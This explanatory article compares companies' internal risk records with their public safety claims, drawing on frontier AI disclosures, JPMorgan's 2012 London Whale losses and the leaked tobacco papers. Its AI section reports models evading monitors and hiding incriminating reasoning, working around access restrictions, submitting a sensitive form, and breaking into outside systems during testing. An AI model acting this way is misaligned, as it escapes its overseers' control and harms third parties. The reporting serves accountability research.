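# How leaks, lawsuits and investigations reveal gaps between companies' internal risk assessments and their public safety claims

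## What companies know about risk, what they say, and how the difference surfaces

Companies that sell hazardous products or take large financial risks study those risks themselves, and they often learn of a danger before outsiders do. Their test reports, statistical models, forecasts and memos make up an internal risk assessment, the company's own record of how likely and how serious a harm is. The public safety narrative is what the company tells customers, investors, regulators and the press about the same risk. The two always differ in length and tone, but there is a gap only when they differ materially at the same date, so that someone who relied on the public version would have judged the risk, or the company's conduct, differently after seeing the internal one.

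Companies seldom volunteer that their internal risk assessments differ from their public safety claims. The gap usually surfaces through forced disclosure, when outside pressure makes internal information public. The classic cases come from tobacco and oil. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, draws on both industries for lessons about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It argues that these developers have the most information about their models' risks, much as cigarette makers once did about smoking. It also warns against assuming that AI companies share the older industries' motives. The warning is fair, since being able to conceal a risk doesn't show that a company has done so.

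### What an internal assessment looks like

Cigarette makers' internal evidence of risk came from laboratory and medical research. Bommasani and colleagues recount that in 1954 manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty while privately funding research that reinforced the link between smoking and disease.

A bank's risk assessment is mostly numerical. Its risk staff calculate a daily figure called value-at-risk, which at the 95% level is the loss a trading portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in twenty. Because a model produces the figure, a new model can cut it sharply without any change in trades, as happened at JPMorgan shortly before its 2012 trading losses.

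Drug companies keep safety data too, but the pricing cases rely mainly on companies' forecasts of what each possible price would earn and how insurers, doctors and politicians would react. US Senate investigators found in 2015 that Gilead Sciences staff had weighed several prices in this way before launching the hepatitis C drug Sovaldi at $84,000 a course. In these cases, the company hid the reason for a price rather than a danger in the drug. They are therefore poor evidence of how often companies hide hazards, but good evidence of how investigators get documents out of a company and how a stated motive can differ from the recorded one.

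Frontier developers test whether their models can do dangerous tasks, such as breaking into computer systems, and compare the results with thresholds set beforehand. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, which means that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In simulations of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags as its predecessor for serious misaligned behaviour, roughly conduct that the developer did not intend and would not accept. The overview also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. The drop in flags could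 therefore mean that Astra behaves better or that monitors catch less of its misbehaviour.

Developers also keep records of incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four types of incident that the company found in testing and in its own daily use of its Claude models. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In another, it worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request, so readers must rely on the company's assessment of how serious each case was.

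### System cards and models used inside the company

The best-known public counterpart of these records is the system card, a report on a model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards that the developer usually publishes when it releases the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is typical in scope. It covers weapons-related knowledge, the ability to automate AI research, hacking skill, resistance to misuse and the model's conduct when it operates a computer on its own. It includes some unflattering results. In one set of security tests, run without the safeguards in customers' versions, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Even a card this frank is still part of the company's public account of safety, because the developer picks most of the tests, writes the summary and doesn't publish most of the transcripts and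 staff comments behind it.

A card published with a release also leaves out any model the company never releases. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, defined internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, instead included any model the developer uses for privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can buy the same model. The wider definition suits an investigator better because a model on public sale may run inside the company with more access and fewer filters, a case that *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) also counts as internal use.

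Anthropic's "Model 2" is the clearest example so far. In August 2026 the company disclosed that its staff used this unreleased model heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Lü Qian's (吕倩) *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (2026) reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on an internal test of 449 real research and development problems, which nobody outside the company could have run, while Mythos 5, then its public flagship, scored 50.3%. Internal use also carries risks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists incidents from the summer of 2026 in which models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems.

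Frontier developers already disclose a good deal. Besides system cards, many publish safety frameworks, which set out the thresholds that trigger extra precautions, and Anthropic also publishes a company-wide risk report every three to six months. The law now requires some of this disclosure. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework. Both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require them to send the authorities periodic, confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for model reports that describe how the developer uses the model in its own work. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies which facts about internal deployments a company must make public.

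### Why outsiders cannot see the gap unaided

Even with all this publication, the comparison remains one-sided because the company runs the tests and decides what to look for and when to stop looking. After Anthropic disclosed three of the summer's break-ins, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, sent a follow-up letter listing questions the company had not fully answered. These included what period and which models its review of 141,006 test runs had covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that these three incidents were the only ones. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the count is low because few incidents occurred or because the review was narrow.

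The company also owns the data and sets the terms on which outside experts see it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had its widest access yet for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. None of the four could veto the final report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have quietly withdrawn partway through, and each could redact non-public facts about itself. METR disclosed that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, and that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement calls. It stood by its conclusions. Still, the absence of criticism in such a report is weak evidence that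 there was nothing to criticise.

Other reviews have been more restricted. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

Anthropic words its ratings of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as grades such as "very low" and "low", and it wrote the argument for each grade itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long review of the report's August 2026 edition, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found several of the supporting claims hard to evaluate as an outsider, especially those that rest on the company's experience with adversarially designed training and on the specific processes used to train the models under review.

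Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could understate its risks if nobody can check, but they think the incentive to mislead is weak because regulators can later hold published statements against the company. This deterrent depends on someone eventually obtaining the company's internal risk assessments to compare with those statements.

### The routes by which it comes out

Sometimes a company supplies that half itself, and quickly. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then still unreleased. Where a company stays silent, the information comes out by one of four routes:

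- In a leak, someone releases internal information without the company's permission and outside any legally protected channel.
- In a protected report, a whistleblower, an insider who reports suspected danger or wrongdoing, uses a channel in which the law forbids retaliation.
- A lawsuit opens files through discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents, although a protective order may keep them confidential and privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers.
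- A government investigation can compel documents or testimony with a subpoena, a legally binding demand, where a mere letter like the congressman's leaves the company room to answer in part.

### Four kinds of gap

The plainest gap is a contradiction, in which a company publicly asserts what its own assessment denies. Bommasani and colleagues report that ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. How strong a contradiction is depends on who wrote the documents and when. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, published a booklet that played down climate risks, six months after a Stanford University engineer had warned its task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". The timing is damning, but the briefing proves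 only that the institute had heard the warning, and it would take another document to show that the institute believed it.

An omission occurs when a company knows of a finding that would change the reader's view and leaves it out, though every sentence it publishes may be true. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), a news article on the August edition, describes how Anthropic's filters against bioweapons information were off for eleven months on 133 million exchanges with outside contractors. An internal setting caused the fault. Lü adds that the setting also turned off logging, so routine monitoring missed the problem. A later review found no evidence of misuse, and Anthropic downgraded the safety verdict it had published in February. If nobody at the company knew of the fault in February, that verdict was an error rather than a gap between what the company knew and what it said.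 The period to examine runs from the fault's discovery to its public disclosure in August.

A changed measure is harder to spot. The company alters the model, test or threshold behind a result, and the public compares the new result with the old one without knowing about the change. A change the company declares openly is not concealment, even if people dispute its substance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, has separate sections on its revised thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz objected to the substance of the second revision, which narrows the biological test to whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. He expects developers to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, which is a reason to read the old and new definitions side by side before comparing verdicts.

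In the last kind of gap, a company gives one reason for a decision publicly and another in its internal records, as in the drug-pricing cases. Model 2 may be another example, but the question is unresolved. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. Mowshowitz could think of other good reasons for holding the model back, including that it might be too dangerous or might help competitors move faster. A plausible alternative motive is not enough to establish a gap, and only the internal record of the decision could show which reason counted.

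### Disagreements, drafts and slips

Honest disagreement among staff does not meet the definition of a gap. A company's assessment is the view adopted by the people with authority to decide, so one researcher's alarmed memo records only that researcher's judgement. Some companies even publish a second opinion. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), for example, published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with one review by two of their colleagues and another by METR. Dissent becomes evidence of a gap if managers accepted it but said otherwise in public, or if the company claimed that its experts all agreed.

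An early draft is weak evidence for a similar reason. It records what its writers thought before they checked it, so comparing it with a later public statement breaks the same-date condition. METR (2026) handled this well when Anthropic was revising part of its February risk report, by publishing both its original review and an updated one, each with an appendix on the differences. A draft does matter when a finding is missing from the final text and no new evidence or argument explains the change.

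Discrepancies can also come from simple mistakes. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its Mythos 5 system card, which had listed alignment risk as "low" instead of the "very low" given in the body. Seven weeks later the company raised its rating to "low", citing the recent security incidents. A reader comparing the uncorrected summary with the August report would have seen "low" in both and missed the change.

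## How to test whether an internal assessment contradicts a public statement

Someone who holds an internal document and a public statement that seem to disagree can test the pair in five steps:

1. Fix the exact words of the public statement, the speaker and the date.
2. Find the company's internal assessment of the same risk as it stood on that date.
3. Show that the speaker knew of the assessment or should have known of it.
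4. Ask whether the difference would have mattered to the audience.
5. Look for internal evidence on the other side.

The order of the steps matters because people who start from the internal document tend to look for a public statement that it seems to contradict. They usually find one, but it is often from another month or about another risk. They also tend to skip the fifth step, which the company's lawyers will raise first.

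JPMorgan Chase's "London Whale" losses of 2012 are a good practice case because two long reports cover the same events from opposing sides. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) presents the findings of a staff inquiry in about 300 pages, with 600 more of exhibits. The bank's management task force had published its own report of about 130 pages two months earlier. Most of the figures match, but the reports differ on how much blame the top executives deserve.

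### The portfolio and the paper trail

The bank's Chief Investment Office, or CIO, invested deposits the bank had not lent out. Its London staff ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The portfolio's net face value grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011 and reached $157 billion by the end of March 2012. One trader, Bruno Iksil, made trades so large that rivals called him the London Whale. Bloomberg and the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about his positions on 6 April 2012, a week before the bank's quarterly earnings call.

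The Senate began hearings that June, and the subcommittee opened its formal investigation in July. It gathered nearly 90,000 documents, listened to recorded phone calls and interviewed staff of the bank and its regulators. The bank co-operated, knowing that the subcommittee could issue subpoenas. Iksil and three London colleagues refused interviews, and the subcommittee could not subpoena them because they lived abroad. To work out what the four knew, the investigators had to rely on emails, instant messages, recordings and the parts of the task force's interviews that the bank read out to them. The recordings are better evidence than those interviews, because the traders spoke before anyone was investigating and the bank did not choose which parts the investigators heard.

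JPMorgan Chase's task force had easier access but was less independent. Its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) describes an inquiry, assisted by outside lawyers, that interviewed managers and staff, read emails and analysed trades, valuations and risk measures. In *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, Gandel (2013) noted that the task force called its views on the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, consistent with the conclusions Dimon had reached about himself. A company's report on itself is most persuasive where it admits something damaging, as the task force did at length about the bank's risk model.

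### Value at risk and the new model

The value-at-risk figure (VaR) that banks calculate each day has an exact definition. Let L be the loss over one day and α the confidence level. Then:

VaR(α) = the smallest amount x for which P(L > x) ≤ 1 − α

Suppose a bank calculates what its current portfolio would have lost on each of the last 100 trading days, and the six largest losses are $90 million, $70 million, $60 million, $50 million, $45 million and $40 million. Losses exceed $40 million on five of the 100 days, so the 95% value at risk (VaR) is $40 million. It would still be $40 million if the largest loss had been $900 million, because VaR doesn't depend on how far losses exceed that threshold. If a model wrongly halved every estimated price move, VaR would fall to $20 million even though the portfolio was the same.

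In mid-January 2012, the value at risk (VaR) of JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) exceeded its $95 million limit and helped push the whole bank over its $125 million limit. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million. Staff also wrote in emails about the request that a better model was coming and would cut the CIO's VaR by about 44%. The bank adopted the model at the end of the month. For 27 January, the old model gave a VaR of $132 million and the new one gave $66 million. The bank had not reduced the portfolio, which roughly tripled over the quarter.

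The task force found that the new model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and that staff copied and pasted data into them by hand. One formula was supposed to measure the relative change in a rate by dividing the difference between the new and old values by their average, but it divided by their sum. The sum is twice the average, so the formula halved every change. For a rise from 100 to 110, it gave 10/210, or about 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or about 9.5%. The task force judged that the error probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR. It did not attribute the whole fall in VaR to this error, because the new model's method also differed in other ways.

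On 13 April the bank published an average CIO VaR of $67 million for the first quarter, compared with about $69 million for the previous quarter, without mentioning that it had changed the model. A reader would have concluded that the CIO's risk was flat. On 10 May the bank went back to the old model and restated the first-quarter average as $129 million. Measured with the same model in both quarters, the risk had nearly doubled.

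This is a changed measure, and the second step of the test shows the gap. In April the bank knew that it had switched models and that the switch had cut the figure by about half. It discovered the spreadsheet error only in May, so it cannot fairly be accused of knowingly publishing a miscalculated number. US securities rules require companies that report VaR to explain material changes in how they calculate it. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* accordingly framed the concern as whether the change in VaR reporting had left investors without adequate disclosure of the bank's risks. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, had also changed model assumptions in a way that made its interest-rate risk look smaller.

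### The forecast that a risk manager called garbage

The bank also calculated a comprehensive risk measure for regulatory purposes, which estimated the loss that a portfolio should exceed in only one year out of a thousand. In late February 2012, the estimate for the London portfolio was $6.3 billion.

Peter Weiland, a senior risk manager in the CIO, wrote on 2 March that the new numbers looked like "garbage", two to three times what the office had seen before. In context, he meant that a result that jumps so far in a few weeks probably contains an error, though the word quoted alone suggests he was dismissing a warning. The bank's head of model risk investigated and replied within days that there was no error. The numbers had risen because the portfolio had grown by $33 billion in contracts that lose money when credit worsens. This reply is much stronger evidence than Weiland's remark, because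 it shows that a specialist inside the bank had checked the alarming number, found the cause and told the office responsible. The CIO still kept enlarging the portfolio until its head, Ina Drew, ordered the traders to stop on 23 March.

The February figure was an estimate of an extreme outcome, though accounts of the case often present it as a prediction that came true, since the eventual loss was at least $6.2 billion. Read literally, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $6.3 billion adds only about $6.3 million to the expected loss. The bank should have worried instead about how quickly the figure had risen.

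### What the executives told analysts

JPMorgan Chase (2012) called the quarter's performance "solid" in its earnings release of 13 April 2012. On the call that morning, an analyst asked about the press reports. Douglas Braunstein, the chief financial officer, said that the bank was "very comfortable" with its positions, that it had taken them under firm-wide risk management, and that they were "fully transparent to the regulators". He said the trading was part of managing the losses the bank would suffer in a severe credit slump. Dimon called the coverage "a complete tempest in a teapot".

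By then the portfolio's reported losses for the first quarter had reached $719 million. On 10 April, the first full trading day in New York and London after the articles appeared, the traders reported a loss of $6 million, then revised it to roughly $400 million about 90 minutes later. The table compares the main internal records with the public statements, using figures collected by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

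| Date of internal record | Internal record | Public statement, 13 April 2012 | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2012 | CIO VaR of $132 million on the old model, $66 million on the new | Average VaR of $67 million, with no mention of a new model | Changed measure |
| January 2012 | Plan to lower the portfolio's regulatory capital charge without paying to close positions | The trades manage the bank's losses in a credit slump | Different stated reason |
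| Late February to early March 2012 | One-year loss of $6.3 billion at 99.9% confidence | "Very comfortable" with the positions | Omission, if the speaker knew of the estimate |
| January to April 2012 | Routine reports to the bank's main regulator without the portfolio's growth and losses | "Fully transparent to the regulators" | Contradiction |
| 31 March and 10 April 2012 | Losses of $719 million for the quarter and about $400 million in a day | "A complete tempest in a teapot" | Omission |

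The contradiction about regulators is the clearest of these because Braunstein made a factual claim that anyone with the files could check. The subcommittee found that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main regulator, had not received the information that would have shown it the portfolio's size and losses. However, the bank did notify the agency that the CIO had breached its VaR limit, and the agency did not follow up. Federal Reserve OIG (2014), the central bank's inspector general, later reviewed the New York Fed's supervision of the same office and found that examiners had never carried out examinations they had planned years earlier. Regulators could have asked for more, but the contradiction remains because Braunstein had told analysts that they regularly received the information, not just that they could request it.

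The evidence on motive is more mixed. The portfolio had begun as protection against a credit slump, and some people at the bank still described it that way in 2012. Senators heard the same account at first, and at a U.S. Senate hearing on 13 June 2012 the committee's chairman said the trades had reportedly been designed to reduce the bank's risk. But the traders had bought so many contracts on the opposite side that the portfolio stood to lose money if credit worsened, and the subcommittee found no documents tying it to particular assets it was supposed to hedge. An investigator can safely write that the positions no longer fitted their stated purpose. To write that Braunstein knew this and hid it, the investigator would need a document showing what he understood about the positions on 13 April.

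The bank disclosed a loss of about $2 billion on 10 May, and its shares fell by more than 9% the next day. In July it put the year's loss at $5.8 billion and cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million because it no longer trusted the values the traders had assigned to their positions. In September 2013 three US agencies and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined it a total of about $920 million, and it admitted to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it had broken securities laws. The US derivatives regulator fined it another $100 million in October. The SEC's case concerned poor internal controls and misstated results, and the agency did not accuse Dimon or Braunstein of fraud over the earnings call.

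### The defence that executives relied on their staff

The bank said its leaders had believed what the CIO told them. The magazine CFO reports that the task force found the CIO had failed to escalate the problem to senior management and the board. The task force also concluded that Dimon "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told". In a filing that accompanied the report, the bank said that Dimon bore ultimate responsibility and had "responded forcefully" once he learned how serious the matter was (quoted in ABF Journal, 2013). The board halved his pay for 2012.

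Much evidence supports this defence. The traders were misreporting. On 16 March they showed a loss for the year of $161 million, while a spreadsheet kept by a junior trader, Julien Grout, indicated that pricing the positions at the midpoint of the market would have added at least $432 million to that loss. In the week before the call, the London office sent senior managers a forecast that put the second-quarter gain or loss no higher than the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who believed that forecast could honestly have thought the newspapers were exaggerating the problem.

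Testing a reliance defence means taking each statement separately and asking what the speaker relied on. Dimon and Braunstein relied on the traders to estimate the likely size of future losses, and the traders misled them. Other statements did not depend on the traders' prices. Staff outside the trading desk handled what the bank sent its regulators, and Braunstein could have checked it with a phone call. Dimon had been told of the coming model change in January, with the request to raise the limit. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also found that before the call Dimon already had information about the portfolio's size and complexity, its three straight months of losses, the steep increase in March and the difficulty of getting out, all of which was bad enough to mention even in the traders' flattering version.

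The portfolio also breached the bank's risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and these warnings should have made a careful executive doubt what he was being told. So the defence is weak against the charge that the executives left out losses and risks they had been told about. It holds up reasonably well against the claim that they knew a $6 billion loss was coming, but few serious critics claimed that.

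### Fact, opinion and vague optimism in US securities law

Securities law has classified statements like these for decades, and its categories are useful even to investigators who will never bring a case. The main anti-fraud rule, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, forbids untrue statements of material fact. It also forbids omitting a material fact if the omission makes what the speaker did say misleading.

The fourth step of the test corresponds to the legal concept of materiality. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court called a fact material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would think it important, or would see it as having "significantly altered the 'total mix'" of available information. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts assess uncertain events by weighing both their probability and their size. The Court refused to set a numerical cut-off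 in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), holding that a drug company could not dismiss reports of patients losing their sense of smell merely because there were too few for statistical significance. The VaR restatement would easily count as material, since the concealed change made risk appear flat when it had nearly doubled. A sharp fall in the share price is also evidence of materiality, though JPMorgan's investors were reacting to the new losses as well as to the earlier failure to disclose.

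Silence alone is usually lawful. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that a pure omission, where the company has said nothing on the subject, does not support a private claim under Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements, although a half-truth, which misleads by leaving something out, does. JPMorgan therefore had no general duty under that rule to announce every internal loss forecast, but once its executives answered a question about the portfolio, their answer could not be misleading.

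Opinions get more protection. *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) concerned a company that said it believed its contracts were lawful. The Court explained that an opinion isn't an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still create liability if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it contains a false statement of fact, or if it omits facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court's example of such an omission was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. *Omnicare* dealt with the documents companies file when they sell securities, but lower courts have since applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5. "Very comfortable" is an opinion. It implies that the speaker has looked at the positions and found nothing seriously wrong, so the legal argument is about what Braunstein had looked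 at.

Lawyers call vague optimism puffery, meaning praise so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it, such as "solid". A federal appeals court had already excused this same bank on that ground in 2009, when shareholders sued over its claim, made in the years of the Enron scandal, that its risk management was "highly disciplined". But the result can depend on context, and the same court had ruled in *Novak v. Kasaks* (2000) that a clothing company's managers could not call their inventory "in good shape" if they knew the opposite was true. "Tempest in a teapot" would look like puffery in a speech about the economy, but analysts heard it in answer to a question about one identified portfolio, where it meant that the reported problem was trivial.

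The law requires stronger proof of what a company knew than the five-step test does. A private plaintiff under Rule 10b-5 must show an intent to deceive or, under appeals court rulings, a high degree of recklessness. Showing that a company should have known is not enough because that is negligence, although the SEC can bring some negligence claims under a different statute. A gap can therefore be real and well documented without amounting to fraud. In 2014 a federal judge in New York let shareholders go ahead with claims over the April statements, and the bank settled for $150 million the following year, leaving the question of intent undecided. These rules protect investors, but someone harmed by an unsafe product may not have bought any shares. California's SB 53 bars misleading statements about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, whether or not an investor relied on them.

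### Common errors

The most tempting mistake is to rely on one alarming message. On 16 March, Iksil told Grout in a recorded call that the difference between their prices and the market's was "getting idiotic". The remark proves that the two traders knew their valuations were wrong, but it proves nothing about Dimon. Before quoting such a remark, an investigator needs to know who received it, what came before it and whether anyone replied. Weiland's "garbage" email shows how much a reply can matter.

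Hindsight can distort the test, because a reader who knows that the loss passed $6 billion will tend to see cautious memos from February as prophetic and reassuring ones as lies. A simple precaution is to write out a timeline that stops on the day of the public statement and judge the speaker only on what it contains. For JPMorgan, the timeline would stop on 13 April and include the losses to date, the model change and the $6.3 billion estimate. It would leave out the spreadsheet error, the restatement and about $5 billion of losses still to come. The executives' statements look misleading on that record too, which makes the criticism much harder to dismiss.

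Even careful readers can see a contradiction between two figures that measure different risks. The published VaR of $67 million was a one-day loss that the CIO should exceed one day in twenty, while the internal estimate of $6.3 billion was a one-year loss that the London portfolio should exceed one year in a thousand, so the gap between them doesn't show that the bank understated its risk nearly a hundredfold. If daily results were independent and normally distributed, the first measure could be converted to the second by multiplying by about 30 (the ratio of the two confidence multipliers, 3.09/1.645, times the square root of 252 trading days). The published $67 million would then correspond to a yearly figure of about $2.0 billion, and the restated $129 million to about $3.8 billion. Real credit portfolios suffer extreme losses more often than a normal distribution predicts, which could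 account for some of the remaining gap to $6.3 billion. Similarly, an AI developer can accurately rate the risk that a model misbehaves as "low" and its hacking ability as "Critical", because the first rating grades the likelihood and severity of a harm and the second grades a skill.

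## Leaked documents: from the source to a record others can check

The five-step test requires an internal record, and outsiders had seen few from the cigarette companies until 1994, when documents leaked from Brown and Williamson, the American subsidiary of British American Tobacco (BAT). Many people handled the documents before anyone could rely on them, and most of the work of turning them into a reliable record came after the leak.

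### From a law firm to a professor's office

In 1988 a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, hired Merrell Williams, an out-of-work teacher with a doctorate in theatre arts, as a paralegal at $9 an hour. According to Cummings and Pollay in *Exposing Mr Butts' tricks of the trade*, he joined a review of millions of pages from Brown and Williamson and BAT, meant to find whatever might hurt the company in court. Williams secretly copied thousands of these pages and kept them after the firm laid him off in 1992.

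For years Williams could not find anyone to use the documents. In 1990 he approached Richard Daynard, a law professor who specialised in tobacco cases. Daynard sent him to a retired *Washington Post* reporter, who thought the legal risk of publishing them was too great. Williams, a heavy smoker with serious heart disease, contacted the law firm in 1993. He offered to return the papers, but blamed his illness on the stress of reading them and threatened to sue unless the firm settled. The firm sued him for theft instead.

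In 1994 Williams gave the papers to Richard Scruggs, a lawyer working with Mississippi's attorney general on the state's lawsuit against the industry. Scruggs and the attorney general took about 4,000 pages to Congress on 6 May. Six days later a box with about the same number of pages reached Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The sender used the name "Mr Butts", after a cartoon cigarette in the comic strip *Doonesbury*.

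### Checking the papers

In *Stubbing out the truth*, Glantz (1996) says he recruited specialists in nicotine addiction, law and science policy, who read the leaked papers for months. He describes no single moment when an expert declared them genuine. Meanwhile, the collection grew to about 10,000 pages. Brown and Williamson itself released some of the added documents to counter press stories, and others came from Congress, which had requested them from the industry. More came from the private papers of S. J. Green, once BAT's chief scientist and a member of its board. The team could then compare the papers from the anonymous box with documents whose origin it knew.

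The company's lawyers then demanded that the university return the "stolen" papers. This was better evidence that the papers were authentic than any laboratory could have provided, because a company can hardly claim forgeries as its stolen property. Peer reviewers for the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) separately checked whether the documents supported the team's conclusions.

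### The company's attempt to get them back

Glantz let reporters and lawyers copy the papers on condition that they didn't name him, so the press credited "a professor". Brown and Williamson guessed that this was Daynard and subpoenaed him. He fought the subpoena for months to give Glantz more time, and a court eventually dismissed it. Meanwhile, Glantz had given the papers to the UCSF library, partly because so many visitors wanted to see them.

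The company learned where the papers were in January 1995, when a lawyer for a barber with lung cancer argued in court that papers in a public library could not be secret. It sent private investigators to watch the archive and demanded the library's records of who had read the papers, which California law keeps private. When the university refused to hand over the papers, the company sued.

The university argued that the documents were already public and that scholars should be able to use them, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Litigation documents*. A San Francisco court agreed on 25 May 1995, and the California Supreme Court rejected the company's appeal on 29 June. The Independent's *US tobacco company loses 'addiction' case* quotes a company lawyer who objected that the decision invited people to steal documents and "launder them through the UCSF library".

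The objection has some force, since the library made public documents that Williams had no right to take. But the university had not asked for the box, and the ruling did not excuse Williams. The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), a case about an illegally recorded phone call. It held that the First Amendment protected a radio host who broadcast the recording, because he had played no part in making it and it concerned a public issue. The person who made such a recording could still be punished.

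### Publication and the archive

JAMA published five articles by Glantz's team on 19 July 1995. More than 30 commercial publishers had turned down the team's book, some because they found it dull and others because their lawyers warned that even a hopeless libel suit would be expensive to defend. The University of California Press published the book, *The Cigarette Papers* by Glantz, Bero and colleagues, in 1996. It opens with sections on the documents' history and the limitations of the evidence.

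*AMA rewrites tobacco history* (1995), a short item in *The Lancet*, pointed out that the national media had reported most of the findings a year earlier. But newspaper readers in 1994 had to trust a reporter's selection. The library put the documents online in July 1995 and had distributed more than 420,000 pages by September 1996. Readers who suspected Glantz, an anti-smoking campaigner, of quoting selectively could now read the full memo.

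The archive also grew beyond the leaked documents. A lawsuit by the state of Minnesota forced the release of about 33 million pages, and in 2001 a $15 million grant allowed UCSF to build a permanent electronic collection. Researchers can now compare the documents Williams selected with files he never saw.

### What the papers showed

*Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), the first of the JAMA articles, concluded that the two companies had recognised more than 30 years earlier that nicotine was addictive and that smoke was "biologically active", for instance by causing cancer. *Nicotine and addiction* (1995) covered research and comments on nicotine by the companies' employees from 1962 to 1984. The table compares the internal record with the public one.

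| Period | Inside the companies | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 to 1964 | Brown and Williamson's general counsel writes that "nicotine is addictive". The company keeps its commissioned nicotine research from the US Surgeon General's committee. | The committee's 1964 report, written without that research, calls smoking a habit and not an addiction. |
| 1960s to mid-1980s | BAT's laboratories study how smoke causes disease. Managers hope to remove the harmful compounds. | The industry says there is no evidence that smoking causes any disease. It secretly pays outside scientists to dispute the case against smoking. |
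| April 1994 | Most of the leaked papers are at least eight years old. | Brown and Williamson's chief executive testifies to Congress that he believes nicotine is not addictive. |

The first row is the strongest because the dates match and a senior company officer wrote the memo. The company plainly withheld information, which misled the official body best placed to warn the public. The 1994 testimony is more famous but harder to use. The general counsel's memo was 31 years old by then, so an investigator has to argue that nothing in between had given the company reason to change its mind. The chief executive had also stated a belief, and proving that he did not hold it would take evidence about him personally. The Justice Department investigated the industry's executives for perjury and brought no charges.

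Company lawyers had steered scientists away from certain topics, and the JAMA team also reasoned that a company unconvinced of the dangers would have had no reason to worry about new research. That inference is a little too strong, because a cautious lawyer might fear an ambiguous result in front of a jury even if the company honestly doubted that smoking caused cancer. The lawyers' conduct supports the charge of concealment, but the written admissions are much stronger evidence.

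### Jeffrey Wigand, the named insider

While Glantz's team worked on documents from an anonymous sender, Jeffrey Wigand was preparing to speak under his own name. He had been Brown and Williamson's vice president of research and development from 1989 until the company fired him in March 1993. He had signed a confidentiality agreement, and later that year he accepted stricter, lifelong terms to keep his severance pay and his family's health insurance.

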